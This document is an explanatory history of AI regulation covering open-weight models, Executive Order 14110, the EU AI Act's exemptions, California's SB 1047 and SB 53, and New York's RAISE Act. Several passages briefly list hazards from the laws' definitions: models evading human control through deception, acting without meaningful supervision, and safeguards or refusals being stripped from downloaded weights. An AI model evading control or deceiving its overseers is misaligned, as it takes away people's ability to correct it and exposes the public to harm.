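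Yann LeCun of Meta signed the statement, as did Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Amba Kak of AI Now. Kak's group wants far more regulation than Andreessen would accept. The signatories could agree because the statement did not reject any particular bill or specify which models, if any, developers should withhold. They said they differed on how to manage and release open-source AI. France's digital minister and three people from Mistral also signed, when both were trying to change the EU's AI Act.

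### Executive Order 14110 and marginal risk

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. It required certain developers to report to the government, but not to get permission before training or releasing a model. The order was aimed at "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, which matters for open-weight models because users can often remove the safeguards.

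Until the Commerce Department wrote a better technical definition, the reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers above it had to report their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected them and what safety tests had found. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. A cluster running constantly at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Probably no existing model had crossed the threshold when Biden signed the order. The order did not cap the size or compute of models, but two weeks later François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, wrote that such caps were like capping the size of databases: "It's pointless and it won't age well" (reposted in Willison, 2023).

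Section 4.6 of the order put off the question of open weights by requiring the Commerce Department to study them. The work went to the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). During the consultation in March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology organized a letter asking the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" before regulating the publication of open models, according to Mozilla (2024). APH Networks' *Mozilla Pushes Feds to Embrace Truly Open, Transparent AI Models* reports that nearly 50 nonprofits, AI firms and academics signed it, including Creative Commons and the open-model developer EleutherAI.

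NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024, judged open weights by their marginal risk, the risk that releasing them adds beyond that already posed by closed models, search engines, textbooks and other existing tools. If one in a thousand would-be attackers could succeed with existing tools and two in a thousand could succeed with an open model, the marginal risk is the extra one in a thousand. Without this comparison, an evaluator might treat a model as dangerous for explaining information available in any university library.

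Advocates of licensing had accepted much the same principle. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm. People who agree on this test can still disagree about the baseline. A new open model may add a lot of risk compared with a closed model whose developer monitors its users, but almost none compared with last month's open model. If officials always compare new releases with existing open models, every release can pass while the total risk from open models grows a great deal. The burden of proof also matters, because good evidence about rare disasters is scarce until one happens.

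In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open weights, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions, but it did not rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government develop the expertise to gather evidence, compare it with set warning signs and act if the risks of some future class of models clearly outweighed the benefits. One benefit, according to NTIA, was that open weights "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers"; another was that they let people use a model without sending their data to anyone. NTIA had officially endorsed the open-source side's main argument, although its advice depended on the government doing the monitoring.

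President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its reporting duty. Days later he signed another order, reproduced by CounselStack, that required agencies to find actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy and to suspend, revise or rescind them. NTIA's report, which Biden's order had called for, was never binding, so there was no rule to repeal.

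Trump returned to the subject in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models and decide which are "covered frontier models", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the oversight as voluntary and "stopping short of formal licensing". As of late 2026, a US developer therefore needs no general federal license to train a frontier model or publish its weights, though export controls can restrict who gets access to a closed model.

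### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have regulated AI mainly by use, with the strictest duties in areas such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added rules for the underlying models. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 exempted most open-source components but explicitly excluded foundation models from the exemption, so a volunteer group that published one would have had duties similar to OpenAI's. Howard feared that the Act might "effectively ban open source foundation models".

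GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and Hugging Face answered in July 2023 with a policy paper issued jointly with Creative Commons, EleutherAI, Open Future and LAION, a nonprofit that publishes training data. Their requests were fairly modest. They asked that putting a component in a public repository should not by itself make someone a regulated provider, that researchers should have some room to test systems in real conditions, and that the duties on foundation models should take account of how people develop and use them.

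Mistral, which three French researchers had started that spring, opposed any binding rules for models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products instead, and Cédric O, the former minister with a stake in the company, lobbied the French government for this position. The German developer Aleph Alpha lobbied similarly in Berlin. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct, initially without penalties.

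The three governments did not get that. The deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 put binding duties on all general-purpose models, with lighter ones for open models that pose no "systemic risk", which was closer to what the GitHub and Hugging Face group had requested. The lobbying very likely helped, but it is hard to say how much, since Parliament had already accepted the case for exempting smaller open-source components and France had its own industrial reasons to protect Mistral. In February 2024 Mistral launched its strongest model, Mistral Large, and sold access to it through Microsoft's cloud and other channels. It did not release the weights, so the exemption for open models would not cover Mistral Large.

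The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models are as follows.

| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
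| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk evaluation and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

For a model to qualify as open, its provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a license that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude models that providers charge for and models whose licenses forbid commercial use or limit the number of users. Meta's Llama models, among the best-known open-weight models, seem not to qualify, because their license requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to make a separate agreement with Meta.

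A separate exemption covers open-source AI systems, meaning finished applications. It does not apply if someone markets the system for a high-risk use, if the Act prohibits what the system does, or if the system falls under the transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes. A hospital or an employer therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by choosing open-source software.

The duties for model providers have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

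The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the level in Biden's order. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can try to show that its model is an exception. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. The Act allows providers to publish such models, but they must assess and reduce the risks, mostly before release if the weights are open.

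The threshold misses some strong models. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model on which DeepSeek-R1 is based, competed with the best American models at its release. It uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, a third of the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues had warned in 2023 that better algorithms would let developers build increasingly capable models below any fixed limit, and they suggested lowering the limit over time. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users, and the model then loses the open-source exemption.

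## California's SB 1047, 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, eighteen months before the EU's duties for model providers took effect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so a state law could bind most of the leading American developers. Three outside groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they campaigned for it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which works on catastrophic risk; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against corporate power. Both houses passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

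### How the text changed

The early version of the bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analyzed in April covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus any model likely to do as well on common benchmarks. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, such as helping to make a mass-casualty weapon. If it could, it made a "positive safety determination" and had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. If it could not, it could train the model only with a safety protocol, strong security and a way to shut the model down, and only if no unreasonable risk remained.

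The benchmark clause would have extended the bill to cheaper models as algorithms improved. By June, Wiener had replaced it with a cost condition, so the bill covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million. The change was good for start-ups, but the bill would no longer cover a later model that had the same abilities and cost less than that to train.

The California Chamber of Commerce complained of a "perpetual catch-22", because a developer cannot test a model before training it. The Chamber exaggerated, since developers could train a model without first determining that it was exempt. Still, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) agreed that this early assessment was confusing, and in June it removed the exemption, so every covered model would need a risk assessment.

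The committee also added a stricter rule that would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. This certificate closely resembled a license, although the committee's staff wrote that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". The final text required yearly audits from 2026 but no longer made release depend on them.

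Wiener accepted the largest set of changes in August. Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains them from a sponsor's point of view in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause and a rule requiring developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices. He also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, which means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

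| | Text of 5 June | After the June committee | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for models judged safe before training | Yes | No | No |
| Standard for preventing harm | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | Same, under a five-member board | Existing state agency, with a nine-member board |
| Statements to the state | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
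| Outside audit | Voluntary | Certificate needed for release from 2028 | Yearly from 2026, not a condition of release |
| When a fine-tuned copy counts as a new model | Over 25% of the original compute | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |

The last row mattered most to people who work with open models. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, and a law has to say when the person who does it becomes responsible for the result. The Assembly committee pointed out that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures, but that the company said a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. A user could change a model with a tiny fraction of the original training, while the first developer stayed responsible until someone had fine-tuned it with nearly a third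 of the threshold compute. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety over such a range, but it kept the compute figure and let the regulator revise it from 2027.

The $10 million floor added in August protected people who adapt models. No agency could lower it, and a hobbyist or small company would never reach it. It did little for a company that releases weights, which would, if anything, have stayed responsible for more of the copies of its model. However, the final wording defines a fine-tuned "derivative" as a copy whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so read literally, it excludes cheaply altered copies. That looks like a drafting error, which a court might have had to resolve.

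### The final duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, along with the heavily fine-tuned versions described above. Starting in 2027, a state agency could change the compute thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under its control. It also had to write and publish a safety and security protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety.

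The developer had further duties before it released the model or used it for anything besides training and testing. It had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms "of comparable severity" also counted.

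The bill required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, and a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The attorney general could sue for damages and for a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. Penalties applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a developer to stop a violation before it caused harm.

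The bill would also have required cloud companies with very large computing clusters to find out who was using enough compute to train a covered model, how those customers paid and whether they intended to train one. The companies would have had to keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down a customer's work. These rules would have identified very few customers, because hardly anyone rents $100 million of computing, but they made identification the default, which the cypherpunks had opposed.

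Employees could report violations, or dangerous models of any size, to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner, and their employer could not retaliate. The protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers who helped assess critical risks. Developers also had to offer an internal channel for anonymous complaints and give monthly updates to the person who had complained.

The bill would also have started work on CalCompute, a public computing cloud for researchers and start-ups. A consortium of 14 people from universities, unions, public interest groups and elsewhere would have designed the cloud, which would preferably have been set up within the University of California. But this part of the bill would have taken effect only if the legislature later funded it.

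The bill did not require developers to get official approval to train or release a model. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) stressed that it created no licensing regime and called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". The bill reserved a seat for the open-source community on the nine-member board that would approve the agency's rules, and it barred board members from having a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

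### The opponents

The Assembly committee's list of 18 June had 39 supporters and 19 opponents, plus two organizations on each side that wanted amendments. The count is a poor measure of either side's strength. The supporters ranged from small AI safety groups and start-ups to the state council of the Service Employees International Union, one of the largest unions in California. The opponents were mostly trade associations, and some had no obvious stake in frontier AI, such as the Flasher Barricade Association and the California Land Title Association. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz did not appear on the list under their own names.

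Trade groups had opposed the bill since February, and the start-up world joined them in late spring. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes how partners at Andreessen Horowitz spoke out and "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster, tried to organize developers. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that the fight reminded him of the Jets and the Sharks in *West Side Story*. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called his aim laudable but predicted that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead.

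Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavorable for AI development, according to ThePrint. The AI Alliance, a group that Meta and IBM founded to promote open AI, opposed the bill, and Mozilla objected to its likely effect on open source. Several well-known academics also objected. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, published an article criticizing the bill in August. Her company makes her less independent than the title "academic" implies, though it does not make her arguments wrong.

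OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on 21 August and said it preferred federal regulation. Fifteen months earlier, its chief executive had asked Congress to require licenses, which would have been stricter than anything in SB 1047. The two positions are consistent if OpenAI only ever wanted one national rule, but Congress was not close to passing one. Senator Scott Wiener pointed out in his reply that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). He also said he would welcome a strong federal law that preempted his own (Los Angeles Times, *AI safety bill passes California Legislature*, 2024).

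Opposition from fellow Democrats may have hurt Wiener most. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to him on 7 August with her objections (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Eight California Democrats in the House then wrote to Newsom, and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker, publicly opposed the bill. After the August amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a further letter thanking the legislature for the changes but citing "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

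California's lobbying reports can show that a company lobbied on SB 1047, but not how much it spent on the bill. The public letters are much better evidence of what each side wanted.

### The supporters

Support from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, gave the bill scientific credibility. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth", according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and a group of film actors and directors also backed the bill. Elon Musk wrote in late August that California should probably pass it, although his company xAI was training models large enough to fall under such a law. Musk had warned about AI for a decade, and the bill would have burdened xAI in the same way as its competitor OpenAI, so there is little support for some people's guess that he wanted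 to burden OpenAI.

The anti-monopoly left was also on this side. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said in the same press release that it was "long past due" to hold large technology companies accountable for their "unchecked power". After the Assembly vote, the group accused those companies in *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) of putting profits over the public interest for decades.

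The Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by large technology companies, argued the opposite. It told the Assembly committee that the bill favored models built on those of established developers and would therefore "entrench the largest incumbent players". This is hard to reconcile with the resistance of Google, Meta and OpenAI, which were almost the only companies the bill covered. If Stigler's account of regulation applied here, they should have welcomed a rule that newcomers would find expensive.

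The anti-gatekeeping coalition was divided over SB 1047. Its open-source developers and investors mostly opposed the bill, while its anti-monopoly wing supported it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group with roots in the encryption fight, appeared on the June list as "support if amended".

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic came closer than any other incumbent to supporting the bill. Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July that it did not support the bill as written, but would if the legislature made all the changes it requested. It mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found "many ambiguities" when it first applied the policy to a product, so it thought regulators were likely to prescribe the wrong precautions.

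Anthropic proposed relying on deterrence. Each company would publish a safety protocol of its own design, and the state would punish companies that lied about theirs. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic also asked the legislature to drop the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause, the uniform prices and the customer checks.

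The August amendments made about half of the changes Anthropic had requested. The legislature kept the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline for incident reports (Anthropic had wanted 15 days) and broad protection for whistleblowers. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". News reports often listed the company as a supporter, which slightly overstated its position.

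Anthropic's letters asked for fewer state powers and more freedom for each developer to decide what its protocol said. These requests are easier to explain if the company believed the risk was real but disliked being supervised. Other requests would have been more effective at keeping competitors out. A critic could still see regulatory capture, since the required protocols resembled the policy Anthropic already had, but OpenAI and Google had similar policies.

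### Jail, open source and start-ups

The most alarming claim came from Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups: developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate" misuse (quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento*, 2024). Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, rightly calls this "flatly untrue". The claim had a basis in the bill, which then required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly swearing to something false. That version also excused a developer who made an honest mistake about a model's safety, provided that it reported the error and stopped using the model.

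The investors' own version was more careful. According to Andreessen Horowitz's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, a developer could be jailed for perjury for misrepresenting a model's abilities to the new agency. That was a fair reading of the early text, although it left out that the misrepresentation had to be deliberate. After 15 August, the bill had no perjury clause and only civil penalties, but existing state law on filing false documents with a public agency would still have applied.

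The claim that the bill would end open source took longer to settle. People feared that every open model would need a kill switch, which can't be built into a file that other people have already copied. The June committee tried to address this, and its staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy". But the committee's definition of a shutdown still included "a covered model" without saying who controlled it. The final text limited the shutdown duty to models and copies that the developer controls.

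The release rule was the real problem for open models. It required a developer's tests to account for later modifications, including the removal of a model's safeguards. A company with a closed model could point to its control over users, but a company that publishes weights has no such control, so a dangerous model that might pass as a closed service could fail as an open one. The rule would have affected no open model in 2024. The largest Llama 3.1 was well under the compute threshold, but a successor trained with three times the compute would have crossed it if the training also cost enough.

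The bill included a partial test of marginal risk. A developer was not responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, but other covered models did not count as an alternative source. At least among the largest models, this closed the loophole in NTIA's approach of judging each release against the last. Supporters of the bill saw this as good sense, but to people who think open weights are a check on power, it meant that the strongest models might have stayed with the few companies that trained them.

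Start-ups that trained models for less than $100 million had no duties under the bill, but it could have hurt them indirectly. If Meta had kept a future Llama closed because of the bill, thousands of small companies would have lost something they used for free. Some critics also predicted that AI companies would leave the state, and one passage quoted by Geek News Central warned of the effect on California's budget, which depends on taxing capital gains. The final text did not limit its duties to companies based in California, so a developer that moved to Texas and kept selling to Californians would probably still have had to comply.

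### Better objections

Opponents had a stronger case on downstream liability. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the person who intends harm should be liable, not a developer who could not foresee or block every misuse. Courts usually treat ordinary tools this way. Anthropic gave the example of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack, where nobody would sue the laptop's manufacturer. It thought AI was different because a developer can train a model to refuse. This argument is good for closed models but weaker for open-weight models, because whoever downloads the weights can often train the refusal away.

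The August text limited developers' liability by requiring that their model had "materially enabled" the harm. If an attacker could have done as well without the model, the developer would not have been liable. But nobody could know how a court would apply those words to a model that twenty people had altered in turn. A cautious legal department might have advised against releasing the weights, even when the risk was small.

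A related problem was that the duties were vague. Developers had to take "reasonable care" against "unreasonable risk" from harms that included an open-ended category. In the bill's defense, negligence law has long used such phrases, and the final text listed what courts should consider, including how a developer's protocol compared with those of similar companies. Still, judges deciding whether a driver was careless can draw on a century of cases, and there were none about bioweapons and language models. Anthropic worried that the attorney general could still seek an order before any harm occurred. A judge might then have had to decide, on very little evidence, whether a company could release its main product.

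This was still much less than a licensing office could do. Daniel Bernstein had needed permission to publish his encryption code. Under SB 1047 a developer could proceed without it, and the state had to prove its case in court.

### The votes

The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed it on 28 August, by 49 to 15 according to Wiener's office that day, or 48 to 16 according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia entry. The counts probably differ because Assembly members can change their votes after the roll call if the outcome stays the same. The Senate approved the amended text 30 to 9 on 29 August.

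Senate opposition grew from one vote to nine while the bill became milder. In May few people outside the industry's trade groups had paid attention. By August legislators had heard from investors, members of Congress and OpenAI. The sponsors said that most Californians were on their side. That may be true, but few voters know the details of such a bill, and their poll answers depend heavily on how the pollster describes it. The legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each house. The bill had enough votes for that in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly.

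### The veto and its explanations

Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for the veto. First, the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. Second, it did not take into account whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, but applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Newsom still agreed that there was a problem to solve, and he was willing to have California act without Congress.

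The first reason has some merit. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold from 2027 but not the $100 million minimum, so the law would not have covered a cheap but dangerous model. Three months after the veto, DeepSeek released V3, a highly capable model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute set as the bill's threshold. But a law that misses some dangerous models can still be worth having, and Newsom's complaint most naturally supports a broader bill, which the industry would have liked even less.

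His second reason is weaker. The bill dealt with mass casualties and enormous damage, which depend more on what a model can do than on whether a bank or a hospital has bought it. Its tests and safeguards applied to a model as a whole, so no one would have had to file a new safety plan for each routine use, such as correcting spelling.

In September, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, Newsom said that he worried about a chilling effect on the open-source community. He did not mention open source in his veto message, which begins with the fact that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In 2025 he signed Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, which also used a compute threshold but imposed much lighter duties, so the threshold is unlikely to have been his deciding reason for vetoing SB 1047. He more likely objected to its liability provisions and limits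 on release, and to the possible cost to an industry the state depends on.

Many people attributed Newsom's veto to pressure, and he was certainly under pressure. The eight House members had written to him, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked for a veto before the bill had passed. Others pointed to his donors in the technology industry or his presumed hopes of running for president. These explanations are possible, but they rest on the fact that he had something to gain. He was not simply doing whatever technology companies asked, since he signed more than a dozen other AI bills that same month, some of them over industry objections.

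The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom (CalChamber, 2024), while Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) called the veto a lost opportunity for the whole country. Newsom set up a group of experts to advise on frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener drew on the group's work when he wrote SB 53, his office later said.

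## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, 2025

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new bill was much milder but had about the same support in the legislature. Its last Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. Both legislatures had been willing to go further than their governors, so what the two laws leave out mostly reflects what the governors would not accept.

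### The working group's advice

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to help develop "workable guardrails" (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). They were Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized the bill in print; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 17 June 2025 and took no position on any bill.

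The report summed up its advice as "trust but verify". Companies understand their models better than officials do, so the state should use their expertise but also require enough disclosure for outsiders to check their claims. The report cited the tobacco industry, which suppressed research on its products, and energy companies whose internal documents described the risks of climate change. It found AI companies secretive, though it did not accuse them of similar conduct. In a 2024 index of transparency, major developers averaged 47 percent for disclosing risks and 31 percent for disclosing what they did about them.

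Bommasani and colleagues called third-party risk assessment "essential", because outside evaluators are more numerous and more independent than a company's own staff. They also wanted legal protection for researchers who test models, since some companies reserve the right in their terms of service to ban or even sue them. They thought the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. One OpenAI model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and OpenAI expected its models would soon be able to help novices create known biological threats.

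The report advised against using general measures of company size to decide whom to regulate, because a small company like DeepSeek can build a very influential model. It also advised against relying on training compute alone, though compute could serve as a simple first filter.

Three weeks later, Wiener added disclosure duties to SB 53, which already dealt with whistleblowers and public computing. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light". Wiener followed the report's advice on "trust" more than its advice on "verify". SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require them to use any, and it does not protect independent researchers. It also relies on company size, measured by annual revenue.

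### The bills side by side

The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with SB 53 and two versions of RAISE. The SB 53 text is from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The June version of RAISE is from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the version that replaced it is from a bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed the following January.

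| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million training such models | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
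| Publication | Safety protocol | Safety framework, plus a report on each new model | Safety protocol | Safety framework, plus a report on each new model |
| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on serious risks | None | None |
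| New liability for harm | Yes, through the attorney general | No | Penalties only | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Public computing | CalCompute, if funded | Plan for CalCompute, if funded | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

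Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can reproduce much of a large model's ability at a small fraction of the cost.

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the results and how it protects its model weights from theft. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. The company must follow its framework, which makes previously voluntary promises enforceable. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risks it has found in its internal use of its models.

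### What answered objections and what only weakened the law

The revenue test addresses most of the worry about small firms. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection first set it at $100 million to spare start-ups, and the final figure of $500 million also exempts some fairly large businesses. A company below that threshold that trains a frontier model must still publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so. A laboratory with billions of dollars in investment and no product to sell could therefore build one of the world's strongest models with almost no duties under the law.

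People who adapt open models also got what they wanted. SB 53 regulates a developer only if it has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations on a model, so someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on an ordinary budget has no duties under the law. The original developer doesn't have to be able to shut down copies of its model, and it doesn't have to answer for what other people do with them. It can publish the weights of a model of any size if it also publishes the required report.

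It has this freedom because Wiener left out SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which had been the main problem for open weights. Leaving it out also freed closed models, which needed the relief less. Keeping the ban only for closed models would have been awkward, because a company could have escaped it by publishing the weights.

Other changes did nothing for small firms or open models. In July 2025, the bill protected "employees and contractors" who revealed critical risks, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The final text protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this to late amendments. An older law still gives other employees the right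 to report violations. That law probably covers a programmer who sees the company break its own framework, but not one who thinks the framework itself is dangerously weak.

The Assembly committee had also wanted developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. The final text does not require this, though it would have taken developers almost no effort. SB 53 also leaves out the yearly outside audits that SB 1047 would have required, and its fines are much smaller. SB 1047 would have allowed at least $10 million for a first violation, while SB 53's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that could be fined.

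### How RAISE changed before it took effect

The earliest text of RAISE, a New York State Senate draft, treated every model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, however little it cost. The version that passed in June 2025 added the $5 million minimum, which protected hobbyists and most academics. But it kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and also applied the ban to a company's own use of the model. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, compared these safeguards to seatbelts and airbags (Gounardes (2025)).

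Hochul objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had a point, since the June text required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risk and defined neither word. But the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed this standard instead of clarifying it. The seatbelt comparison no longer fits very well, because carmakers must meet government safety standards, while AI developers in New York will write their own.

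Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reports that Hochul proposed her changes after lobbying from the technology industry. The amended act closely tracks California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out, but New York kept its 72-hour deadline and added a regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will be able to write rules, including ones that impose further reporting duties.

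To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file with this office a statement naming its main owners. It must also pay a share of the office's costs. This looks a little like licensing, but the office does not judge whether the model is safe, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

### Supporters, opponents and lobbying

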